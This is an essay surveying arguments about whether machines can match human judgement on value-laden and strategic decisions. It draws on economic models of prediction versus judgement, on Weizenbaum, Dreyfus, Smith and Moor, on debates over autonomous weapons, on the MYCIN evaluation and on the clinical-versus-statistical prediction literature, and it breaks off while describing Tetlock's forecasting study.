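# Can machines match human judgement on value-laden and strategic choices?

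## What a choice consists of and what is being compared

Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since at least the 1970s about whether machines can match human judgement, and economists and military officers have since joined them. The machines they discussed in the 1970s played checkers and advised doctors on antibiotics. Today the machines include language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, answer questions and carry out tasks in words. Some choices depend only on predicting what will happen, such as which of two routes will be quicker or which horse will win. Others also depend on which aims matter and how much, as when a hospital decides whom to treat first or a government decides whether to fight. Most of the disagreement is about this second kind of choice.

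### The parts of a decision

Making a careful decision involves gathering information, making predictions, making a value judgement and acting. These steps are easy to confuse because the same person usually does all of them. A prediction is an estimate of an unknown fact, or of what will happen if the person takes a given option. A value judgement settles which aims matter and how much each counts against the others. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Digitopoly, 2016) gives a medical example. A doctor predicts one outcome from treatment A and another from treatment B, weighs the two in light of the patient's age, lifestyle and family status, asks how the patient feels about the risks and side effects, and then administers A. The patient's feelings about side effects are part of the value judgement, so the doctor would need to ask about them even if both predictions were perfect.

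Economists write the same structure as a formula, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the standard version. The decider picks an action x. What follows depends partly on the state of the world, θ, which the decider does not know. A prediction, s, sharpens the odds on each state into a probability distribution F(θ | s), and u(x, θ) is the payoff from action x in state θ. The best action is the one with the highest average payoff, weighting each state by its probability:

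∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Better forecasting improves F and leaves u alone. The function u is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that better outcomes get higher numbers, and textbooks normally take it as known. Agrawal and colleagues ask how the decider comes to know it. They call that process "judgement" and assume that only people can carry it out. (This is a premise of their model, which they think reasonable given what AI could do at the time. They do not test it.)

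Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knows for certain whether the payment is legitimate or fraudulent, it needs only a ranking of outcomes, which nobody disputes: it approves legitimate payments and refuses fraudulent ones. Under uncertainty, it needs to know how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that approving a legitimate payment earns 2, refusing one costs 10 in lost goodwill, approving a fraud costs 100 and refusing a fraud costs nothing. The bank then does best to approve whenever the chance of fraud is below about 10.7 per cent. If it ignores the lost goodwill, the cut-off drops to about 2 per cent. The bank would therefore approve a payment with a 5 per cent chance of fraud under the first set of payoffs and refuse it under the second, even though the prediction is the same.

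A perfect prediction would be enough to settle the bank's decision, though, because the bank's aims do not conflict once it knows the facts. Many other choices involve aims that still conflict when all the facts are known.

### Closing a plant

Suppose a firm must either close a plant or shrink it. Closing it would save 40 million and eliminate 900 jobs, while shrinking it would save 10 million and eliminate 100. Everyone accepts these figures, so the choice requires no further prediction.

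Closing saves 30 million more than shrinking but eliminates 800 more jobs, so it is the better option only if keeping a job is worth less than 37,500 in savings (30 million divided by 800). A director who would give up at most 20,000 in savings to keep a job should vote to close, while one who would give up 60,000 should vote to shrink. Neither has misread the figures. They disagree about how much a job is worth, which a forecast can't settle.

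The choice also depends on forecasts. If the accountants find that closing would save only 34 million, the threshold falls to 30,000, and a director who values a job at 35,000 switches from closing to shrinking. The directors at 20,000 and 60,000 don't change their choices. The list of options matters too. Leaving the plant alone saves no money and cuts no jobs, and shrinking is better only for a director who values a job at less than 100,000. So a director at 120,000 prefers shrinking to closing, but would rather leave the plant alone.

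Economists can forecast some consequences of unemployment, such as lost tax, the cost of retraining and perhaps illness. These estimates are useful because they add to the accepted figures and turn part of a vague worry into a prediction. But they don't determine how much weight the firm should give to harm to other people, or how a year of illness compares with a million in savings.

A machine could study the board's past decisions and predict the number the board would use, but that would be a prediction about the board. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the trouble with treating predicted behaviour as if it were a preference. Recommender systems predict clicks to try to identify what people want, but people can click mindlessly. Similarly, if a board closed three plants in a panic, its record would imply that it put a very low value on each job,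 which it may not endorse on reflection. Somebody has to decide whether the old number is still the right one to use.

Military choices have the same structure, with higher stakes. *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (DeWees, Umphres and Tung, 2021) divides a choice slightly differently, into listing the alternatives, listing the possible results of each, estimating how likely each result is, and trading off the values at stake. Even a commander with perfect information, who knows that the mission will succeed and that the pilot will die, can still be torn over that trade-off. In the paper's example, a commander gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to losing a fighter jet. She should then be indifferent between destroying one carrier with no losses and destroying two carriers while losing two fighters, since both come to 1,000.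 If she strongly prefers one of them, the points are wrong and she should change them. The points are an exchange rate, like the 37,500 per job, and their accuracy depends on how well the commander understands what she cares about.

The parts of a choice cannot be completely separated. Describing the plant only by its savings and its jobs leaves out the suppliers, the river and the town's football club, and that omission is a value judgement made while gathering information. Handing the "factual" parts to a machine therefore does not keep values out of them, because somebody has chosen what to measure.

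### Strategic decisions and extra-technical aims

A strategic decision is a high-stakes, hard-to-reverse choice that commits an organisation or state to a course of action under uncertainty. Closing a plant is a modest example, because the firm cannot easily get 900 trained people back, and going to war is an extreme one. Approving a card payment is not a strategic decision, even if a bank does it millions of times a day.

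An extra-technical aim is one that technical analysis of the problem does not supply, such as fairness, honour or peace. An engineer can work out the cheapest way to run a plant, but engineering cannot determine whether the firm owes anything to people who have worked there for thirty years. Such aims can drop out of a process without anyone deciding to remove them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither* describes an Australian compliance programme built around automated decisions. Officials who looked at individual cases had been able to take compassion, fairness and respect into account, but the automated process did not allow for this.

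Strategic decisions usually combine hard predictions with contested aims. The predictions are hard mainly because there are few precedents. Machine learning needs many examples, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, mention presidential elections, held every four years, as events that may never provide enough data for a machine to learn from. Similarly, a firm may close only one large plant in a generation. The aims are contested because such large decisions affect many people who want different things. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, accordingly classify strategy and command as tasks with sparse data and difficult judgements.

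The two difficulties also make each other worse, as the card example showed. Someone who knows what each option will bring only has to say which result is best, but someone who faces odds has to say *how much* better one result is than another, because that determines which risks are worth taking. So when the outcome is uncertain, value judgements have to be more precise, and this happens in just those cases where people agree least about values.

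Some choices depend more on strategy and others more on values. A company close to bankruptcy may have survival as its one overriding aim but no idea how to achieve it. A government dividing a fixed compensation fund among victims may know exactly what each scheme would pay to whom, and have to decide only which is fair. Evidence that machines do well in the company's position would give little reason to think they would do well in the government's.

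### Two senses of "judgement"

Writers on this subject use the word "judgement" for two different things, and some apparent disagreements come from nothing more than that.

For the economists, judgement means determining what outcomes are worth, which is u in the formula above. By this definition, a board that writes "50,000 per job" into a spreadsheet has exercised judgement, even if it copied the figure from a competitor. The economists' usage is not quite consistent, either. In their 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues say that people exercise judgement when they cannot describe the objective in advance, in code for instance, and that anything describable could in principle become part of what a machine predicts. If judgement is whatever nobody can yet describe to a machine, then "machines cannot do judgement" is true by definition, and the interesting question is how much still cannot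 be described.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith uses "judgement" in a far more demanding sense. He contrasts it with "reckoning", the calculation at which computers excel, and describes it as dispassionate deliberation that is grounded in ethical commitment and responds to the situation at hand. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that a system with judgement must care about what it is thinking about. The board that copied 50,000 from a competitor has not shown judgement in his sense, nor has a director who calculates the number skilfully without caring whether it is right.

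If a machine recommends a figure for the value of a job and gives reasons that the directors find convincing, an economist could say that it has done some of the work of judgement. Smith could accept every fact about its performance and still deny that any judgement had taken place. They would mean different things by "judgement", so a better test of the machine would not settle the disagreement. "Value judgement" is the safer phrase for the economists' idea, since it covers deciding what something is worth and leaves open what sort of mind has to do it.

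### Three separate questions

We can ask whether a machine can reach choices as good as a person's, whether it can reach them in the right way, and whether anyone should give it the power to decide. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, though people often argue as though it did.

Before comparing a machine's judgement with a person's, it helps to check which part of the decision the machine made. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) imagines a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff. In fact, the computer has only worked out which 20 per cent of the employees have the least seniority. People chose the 20 per cent figure and presumably also chose seniority as the criterion, so asking whether the computer chose well would wrongly credit it with their decisions.

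The quality of a choice is hard to compare when the aims are in dispute. If a machine recommends closing a plant and an experienced manager recommends shrinking it, their figures may be identical, and marking the machine wrong then assumes that the manager has weighted the aims correctly. The same problem affects choices that look much easier to measure. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compares an algorithm's predictions about defendants with judges' decisions, and concludes that the value of such tools depends on specifying the scope of the payoffs, that is, what the decision is supposed to achieve. If a judge has aims beyond the outcome the algorithm predicts, the algorithm can forecast better without deciding better. The result also depends on which person the machine is compared with, since it might do better than a tired manager at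 the end of the quarter and worse than the best one in the industry.

How a machine decides can be judged separately from how good its choices are. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Moor quotes, granted that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in law and psychiatry, but objected that they would do so on bases "no human being should be willing to accept". A long record of good decisions would not answer that objection.

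Moor distinguishes power from ability. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the authority to. A perfectly able machine may have no authority, and Moor thinks it could be right to use a machine that is less able than people for dangerous or tedious work such as prolonged space travel, to spare people from doing it. Power can also shift to a machine without anyone deciding to transfer it. In the 2018 model of Agrawal and colleagues, a person with formal authority over many decisions but limited attention does best to let the machine's prediction settle some of them, including some that the person's own input would have improved.

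Three views dominate the debate. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb hold that machines should predict and people should set the aims, and Goldfarb and Lindsay apply this idea to war. Smith holds that judgement needs a stake in the outcome, which no existing machine has. Moor holds that we should judge the competence of a machine or a person by its record of decisions and the reasons behind them, although he too would never let computers decide our basic goals.

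## The view that judgement needs a stake in the outcome

Some people think that judgement requires caring how things turn out, or at least having a life in which it matters, and that computers do neither. On this view, a machine could recommend the right option every time and still not be judging. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for versions of it in the 1970s, and Brian Cantwell Smith, who distinguished judgement from reckoning, defended another in 2019. If Dreyfus is right, machines will make worse choices than skilled people do, whereas Weizenbaum objected to some uses of computers even where the computer chooses correctly.

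### Weizenbaum's outsider

At MIT in the 1960s, Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in a program that understood nothing, and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. He set out his objections in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

Weizenbaum objected to using artificial intelligence for certain purposes, though he did not claim it was impossible. The University of St Andrews' lecture slides *What computers shouldn't do* list law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among his examples. He also distinguished deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computational activity that can eventually be programmed, while choosing is the product of judgement and includes non-mathematical factors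 such as emotion.

Weizenbaum argued that computers should be kept out of courtrooms and clinics because understanding people well enough to sentence or treat them requires having lived as a person, which includes having been a child, having depended on others and expecting to die. Even people are outsiders to one another to some degree. He thought that an American judge, however fair and intelligent, could not sit in a Japanese family court. He cited a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes deferred to the courts of Puerto Rico on local law, because someone brought up within a legal system absorbs emphases and unwritten practices that nobody could get from books. A computer has had no upbringing, so in his view it is an outsider to every human concern. It may still reach the correct verdict, but without the understanding that a human judge draws on, and Weizenbaum thought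 that people should not accept verdicts reached without it.

Moor replies that being an outsider shows a lack of information, which is different from a lack of competence. The American judge needs briefing, and after enough of it he might do the job well. (Companies in a cross-border dispute often pick an arbitrator from a third country because they want an outsider.)

This reply works for anything a briefing can convey. Holmes argued that some of what insiders know is not in the books, and perhaps no briefing would convey it. If so, the outsider should misjudge cases that depend on unwritten practices, and people who grew up with those practices should be able to spot his mistakes. So this part of Weizenbaum's argument predicts particular errors that we can look for.

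The remaining objection is to the basis of the decision. Weizenbaum worried that nobody can understand large AI programs. The St Andrews slides illustrate this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how it works without knowing why it made a particular move. A defendant reasonably wants reasons he can dispute, and obscure grounds that produce a correct verdict in one case may not do so in the next. But English and American juries give no reasons either, and the objection would not apply to a machine whose reasons people could check. The objection is therefore to opacity, which can affect decisions by insiders as well as outsiders.

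Weizenbaum also worried about people's habit of treating every question as one about means, which he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason". Another set of St Andrews slides, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, recounts his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They felt that a moral objection would not be enough, so they suggested using landmines widely instead. They had turned a value judgement into a technical problem. No computer forced them to do this, but an organisation that puts its hardest choices to machines built for technical problems could easily pick up the same habit.

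### Dreyfus on bodies and skill

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules, even unconsciously. They see what matters in a situation because they have bodies that get tired and hurt, and because their needs and projects make some things stand out. A programmer who tries to give a computer the same grasp by listing facts also has to supply rules about which facts are relevant, then rules about when those rules apply, and so on without end.

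Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described how adults acquire a skill. Beginners follow rules. As situations get more complicated, learners have to choose a plan without a rule to settle the choice, so they feel responsible for the result. They are pleased when the plan works and miserable when it doesn't. Dreyfus came to think that learners need this involvement to become experts, and that those who stay detached stop improving. If so, people develop good judgement partly by having a stake in the outcome. For example, a manager who closed a plant and then met the families may have learned something that a person who only read the file did not.

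The argument about endless rules was strong against the programs of its day, whose facts and rules people wrote by hand. Machine learning gets around much of it. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a critique of arguments against autonomous weapons, points out that a programmer can have a machine infer principles from large sets of sample cases instead of stating them. The Dreyfus brothers had already argued in a 1988 article, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, that a network that learns from examples will generalise as people do only if it shares their needs and emotions and has a body as easily injured as theirs. Language models now pick out what is relevant in ordinary text without any of these, which counts against the strong form of that claim. It doesn't show that they can do the same in every situation a person might face.

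Dreyfus's account of skill may well be true of people, but it describes how people become experts, and there could be other ways. Deep Blue reached the top of chess by searching enormous numbers of positions, which is nothing like a grandmaster's intuition. Chess does have a fixed definition of winning, though, and closing a plant does not. Dreyfus's account is also hard to apply to strategic decisions, because his experts learn from many cases with results they can see and feel. A nurse or a driver gets that experience, but a manager who closes one plant in a career hardly does. So the human advantage he describes should be smallest in the rare, large choices where people most want to claim it.

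### Smith on commitment to the world

Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the most general version of the case. He uses "reckoning" to mean working with representations without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. To have judgement, he argues, a system must be concerned with the world itself and treat the world as the standard its own picture must meet. It must be able to tell appearance from reality and care which is which. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes his requirement that "that difference must matter, to it". Smith thinks judgement also requires a sense of self, because a system cannot take something to be an object unless it takes itself to be a knower.

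Part of the argument rests on what Smith calls registration, which means finding the world intelligible in terms of objects and properties. In his view the world does not come already divided up, so dividing it in a way that suits our projects takes intelligence. When a board is deciding whether to close a plant, a reckoning system can find the best option given a spreadsheet with columns for savings and jobs. A director with judgement may notice that the spreadsheet leaves out the river, because she cares about the plant and the town themselves, which the spreadsheet only describes.

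The stake Smith requires is in getting the judgement right, not in who gains from it. He calls judgement dispassionate, meaning fair and open-minded. A personal interest in who wins is a defect in a judge, which is why courts disqualify a judge who owns shares in one of the parties. A machine with no shares and no career has the advantage of less personal interest than many directors, but that does not give it the commitment Smith wants.

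Smith says that no approach to AI he knows of has begun to address how to build judgement, though he does not say that only human beings could ever have it. He feared that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that need judgement, and that, impressed by reckoning, they would come to expect less than judgement from one another.

People often fall short of his standard too. Smith presents judgement as something that human thinking should aspire to, and a tired board that wants to get home may not manage it. Anyone deciding whether to use a machine needs to know how often the available people exercise judgement and what it costs when they don't. Smith also gives no procedure for sorting tasks into those that need judgement and those that need only reckoning, and some moral theories reject the division altogether. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces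 the most wellbeing, could regard finding it as an enormous calculation. (Somebody would still have to decide whether to be a utilitarian.)

Smith's argument does contain a practical warning that a system indifferent to the truth has nothing to stop it from carrying on when its picture of the world goes wrong. But engineers can build a system that checks its estimates against new measurements, flags what doesn't fit and revises. Smith could reply that the errors still matter only to the engineers. That may be true, but if the system catches as many errors as a person who cares about the truth would, the two sides no longer disagree about what it will do.

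### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser tried to state an objection that would survive any improvement in performance. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Their first argument is that morality cannot be codified. Their second grants, for the sake of argument, that the weapon always chooses as a just soldier would:

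1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons. Doing what those reasons support is not enough.
2. To act for a reason, one needs certain attitudes, such as a belief and a desire that together produce the act, or an attitude of taking something to count in favour of it.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So an autonomous weapon never acts for the right reasons, even when it does the right thing.
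5. So there is a moral objection to letting it decide whom to kill.

The first premise comes from just war theory, which concerns when and how it is permissible to fight. It holds that a state needs a just cause for going to war and must also fight *because* of that cause. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki 2021) explains that Purves and his colleagues extend this requirement from the decision to go to war to everything that soldiers do on the battlefield. They support this with the example of a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself from invasion. He takes no pleasure in killing. He follows orders and spares civilians as the rules require, but he never sees other people's suffering as a reason for or against anything. They argue that anyone troubled by sending him to fight should be equally troubled by sending an autonomous weapon.

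Dombrovszki is not persuaded. In an army, responsibility runs up the chain of command, so it may be enough for the commander to give the order with the right intention. He doesn't see the comparison with the sociopath as a problem either, since armies want a machine that follows directions precisely and has no moral sense of its own.

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, accepts that reasons matter but argues that this favours autonomous weapons over regular troops. Regular troops are likely to act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee it, and some soldiers kill out of hatred. A machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. Young thinks only ideal troops would be better than the machine in this respect.

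Numbers make it easier to judge how strong the objection is. *Should we stop killer robots* imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral reasons that does so 5 per cent of the time. In a hundred attacks, the soldier would hit the wrong target fifteen more times than the machine. It is hard to see how his motives could outweigh those extra mistakes for the people he wrongly attacks.

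Purves and his colleagues say that their objection is strong but that other considerations can outweigh it, such as the machine making fewer mistakes, and they do not call for an absolute ban. They consider landmines that could distinguish soldiers from civilians. Their objection applies to these mines and not to ordinary ones, which do not select their targets, yet they accept that the discriminating mines would be better at sparing civilians. The argument therefore gives a reason against using the machine but does not establish how strong that reason is, and it is not meant to show that the machine chooses worse.

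The objection to autonomous weapons may have more to do with the person under attack than with the quality of the attacker's mind. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that when soldiers give up their right not to be targeted, they do so only to other human agents. On their view, a machine cannot understand the value of a human life, so a commander who sends one to kill soldiers disrespects them. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that moral duties in war require each side to be able to imagine changing places with the other, and machines are not concerned with mortality as people are. Basing the objection on the person under attack is more promising, because it explains why the objection could persist however well the machine aims.

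### Whether moral judgement needs consciousness

The third premise, that machines lack the attitudes needed to act for a reason, often rests on the idea that machines feel nothing. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, for example, argues that algorithms are "moral zombies", and that an agent can respond to moral reasons only if it feels their pull.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disputes this. She uses "consciousness" to mean phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, such as the way pain hurts. She agrees that a moral agent must have access consciousness, which means having information available for reasoning and memory. Beliefs don't seem to need any feeling. A woman can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take her passport to Zurich because of that belief, without the belief feeling like anything. Semler argues that intentions and at least some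 desires work the same way, so an agent that felt nothing could still act for reasons.

She then divides responding to moral reasons into parts. Suppose a man can take a short path home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it against the short path, and be able to change his route because of it. Feelings help people do all of this, often by making them quicker. But someone can learn of another person's pain from a report, give it weight and act on it without feeling anything. Feelings can also mislead, as when fear or self-interest pulls against what a person knows to be right.

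A harder objection, from Raffaele Rodogno, is that an agent without moral emotions misses part of what "wrong" means. He compares the agent to a blind person with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the inferences that sighted people draw about red, but he thinks she misses part of what "red" means. Semler replies that this demands too much, since the blind person plainly has the concept of red. Similarly, an agent that had never felt pain would not know what pain is like, but it could know that people want it to stop and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

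Semler's case against a strict requirement of consciousness is persuasive, though it has limits. She argues partly from an imaginary being that functions exactly as a person does but feels nothing, and someone who thinks feeling is essential to moral thought may deny that such a being is possible. She also does not claim that existing AI systems are moral agents. She allows that an agent without feelings might have to be more sensitive in other ways to compensate, and experiments would be needed to show how well any real machine does that.

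Other writers think machines lack something else. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, also rejects the consciousness requirement, because people competently recognise moral agents without knowing which non-human beings are conscious. But he thinks a moral agent must be both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons, and that artificial systems normally fail to be both at once. Many rely on people's judgement about morality, so he doesn't regard them as responsible for what they do. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, says that to make a moral judgement is to stand back from one's own motives and ask whether acting on them would be good. On this view, a system that learns to maximise a specified reward cannot ask whether pursuing that reward is good. A system trained to predict people's moral verdicts cannot stand back from them either, and may simply preserve the mistakes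 of its time.

Sparks sees no reason to think that building a machine with this kind of distance is impossible, but success would be uncomfortable. A board that wants its instructions carried out may prefer a machine that never questions them, and a machine that can recognise wicked instructions could also refuse good ones by mistake.

### What language models change

Language models are unusual outsiders because, unlike Weizenbaum's computer, which had no access to ordinary human life, they have learned from an immense amount of what people have written about it. Their training already covers much of what Moor would put in the briefing. It may not cover Holmes's unwritten practices, except where someone has described them in writing.

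At a symposium the year after Smith's death, Mitchell argues that his criticism still applies. She counts AI's gold-medal performances in mathematics competitions, and even its fluent conversation, as reckoning. Chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires, but in her view they have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake. She also says that AI cannot yet deal reliably with "everything else", the situations its training did not cover.

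These two claims need different evidence. Mitchell's claim about "everything else" gets weaker if models cope with more and more unfamiliar situations, and stronger if they keep failing in ways that people don't. Neither result would be direct evidence about whether anything is at stake for them. Someone could agree with her that models have no stake in the outcome and still expect the model to make the right recommendation about the plant.

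Semler grants that some existing systems use moral concepts accurately, but thinks that having a concept may take more, such as the ability to recombine it freely with others. For moral understanding she borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, putting it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. A tester can check a language model for all of these. A fluent explanation is weak evidence by itself, because the model may have produced its answer in some other way, so it helps to change the facts and see whether the answer changes. In Semler's example, an agent has to divide money between two people. A model's division should change if it learns that one of them stole from the other, but not if it learns only that their names are different.

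## The view that competence must be tested, in machines and in people

Weizenbaum, Dreyfus and Smith reasoned from what judgement is to what machines can or should do. In 1979 James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, argued that a computer's ability at an intellectual task is an empirical matter, and that for most kinds of decision the only way to find out is to gather evidence. He added that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match people.

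Moor thought both camps had claimed more than the evidence supported. In 1958 the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Dreyfus had concluded that further significant progress was extremely unlikely. Moor agreed with Dreyfus that people usually grasp a situation as a whole, without noticing any analysis. But a process that seems to follow no rules may follow some that we are not aware of, and a computer might be able to carry them out.

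### Clear and fuzzy standards

According to Moor, how we should test a decision maker depends on how easily we can mark its decisions as right or wrong. Under clear standards, every decision is one or the other. A bet on a horse either wins or loses, so a bettor who keeps picking winners is competent even if he can't explain how he does it. Under fuzzy standards, such as those for choosing a career or grading essays, many decisions are hard to mark as right or wrong. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but a colleague can ask why an essay got a B and judge whether the reasons are good. The fuzzier the standard, the more justifications matter relative to the record. Most decisions fall between these extremes.

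Moor thought we could judge a machine's competence without looking inside it, just as we judge people competent without examining their brains, though knowing how a program works can help to find faults. He also thought it rarely useful to ask whether a computer decides on the same basis as a person, because the answer depends on how one describes the process. He therefore rejected Weizenbaum's objection to the "bases" of computer decisions. In his view, internal workings matter only if they make a computer's decisions unreliable, and a computer might one day give excellent justifications for its decisions.

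### Samuel's checkers program and MYCIN

Moor illustrated clear standards with a checkers program that Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, had begun in the 1950s. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of board features, such as how many squares a player could move to. It learned which features to weight more heavily by playing many games, some against itself.

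Moor reported that the program had beaten a champion, but said that establishing its competence would take a substantial record against varied opponents. He was right to ask for more. In an account reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Jonathan Schaeffer found that Robert Nealey, the opponent in the famous 1962 game, did not win the Connecticut championship until 1966. Nealey lost through a blunder, then failed to exploit one by the program. In a six-game rematch he won once and drew the rest. Schaeffer adds that in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world title. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel gives a slightly different score, with four losses by post to the world champion and a draw in one hurried game over the board, but he says that the program could not outplay masters.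 A later program, Chinook, took the world title in 1994, when the champion withdrew because of his health after six draws.

Moor's example of decision making with fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It had more than 200 rules and could show a doctor why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. Moor cited a preliminary evaluation in which experts accepted 75 per cent of its recommendations.

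Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) published a more careful test the same year in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. MYCIN, five specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a student each recommended treatment for ten difficult cases of meningitis, using the same written summaries. Eight specialists from elsewhere then rated all 100 prescriptions, including the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that a computer had produced any of them. They found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65 per cent of ratings, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for the Stanford specialists and 30 per cent for the student.

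The best of the Stanford specialists scored 50 out of 80, only two ratings behind MYCIN. With ten cases, this result puts MYCIN among the specialists but does not show that it was better than all of them. The raters also disagreed with one another. In one case, four of the eight had chosen penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four had added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

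Yu and colleagues also checked whether each treatment would have worked against the germ that doctors eventually identified. MYCIN never failed on this test, and neither did the Stanford specialist whom the raters liked least. Ratings and test results can differ because covering every possible germ may require extra drugs, which can be toxic and bring on new infections. The patients' own doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, though one drug or none would have been enough in six of them. How much of that harm to accept for a smaller chance of missing the germ is a value judgement, and every rater had to make it. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that values are intertwined with computer decisions in general, so nobody can reserve questions of value for people as neatly as Moor hoped.

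The trial also differed somewhat from the test Moor had in mind. The raters saw prescriptions without MYCIN's explanations, so their ratings measured how far experts agreed with its decisions, not how well it justified them.

### Clinicians and formulas

MYCIN's score of 65 per cent would look poor if the specialists had scored 90. Judging a machine's score therefore requires a human score for comparison, and psychologists had been collecting such scores since the 1920s.

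Researchers have compared two ways of making predictions from the same kind of information about a person: a professional weighs it and reaches a judgement, or somebody puts it into a formula or table. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the earliest comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He counted how many of 21 factors were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

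A 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia found a much larger gap. A 30-item scale correctly predicted the result for about 81 per cent of 343 patients (an average over the groups that Grove and Meehl list), while the psychiatrists were right for about 45 per cent. Many of the items were the psychiatrists' own impressions, so they had noticed useful things about their patients but combined them badly. Kuncel (2013) reports that several reviews found the same pattern, in which people collect information effectively but combine it less effectively.

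Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gathered about 20 such studies. In all but one, the formulas equalled or beat the clinicians. Meehl counted the exception as a win for the clinicians, but a later check found an error in its statistics, and Grove and Meehl treat it as a tie. A larger review covered 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. By Grove and Meehl's count, the formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were better in eight. "Clearly better" meant a gap at least as large as the one between 50 and 60 per cent correct.

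*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report of that review, puts the average advantage of formulas at about 10 per cent. It found a substantial advantage in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the analysis, so the count of 64 out of 136 is the top of the range. Aegisdottir (2006) looked only at mental health practitioners and found a 13 per cent advantage for formulas in the most rigorous group of studies. Formulas do not always beat clinicians, but even a tie reflects poorly on the clinicians, who usually had more information and cost more.

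Experience made little or no difference to accuracy. This is a problem for Dreyfus's account of how people become experts. But many clinicians seldom find out whether their predictions were right, so Dreyfus could reply that they never had the chance to learn from the results.

Clinicians objected that statistics describe groups while they treat individuals. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. He would be foolish to ignore the odds just because he plays only once. Meehl did allow an exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should overrule the formula. This matters for strategic decisions, where unusual facts are common. But professionals find such exceptions too often, and the studies include all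 the occasions when they relied on a special fact that turned out not to matter.

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes presented evidence in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that formulas could predict better than clinical intuition even when all their weights were equal. One of his examples predicts that a couple is happy if they have sex more often than they argue. Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that this was true of 28 of 30 happy couples and none of 12 unhappy ones. These samples are tiny, and Grove and Meehl found that properly weighted formulas did best in the larger literature. Dawes's result still suggests that much of a formula's advantage comes from applying the same rule to everyone.

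### Political experts and noise

Forecasting wars and elections is closer to strategy than clinical work is, since clinicians see many similar patients. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing experts on such forecasts. His study covered 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping it or gaining it at the next election. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10.

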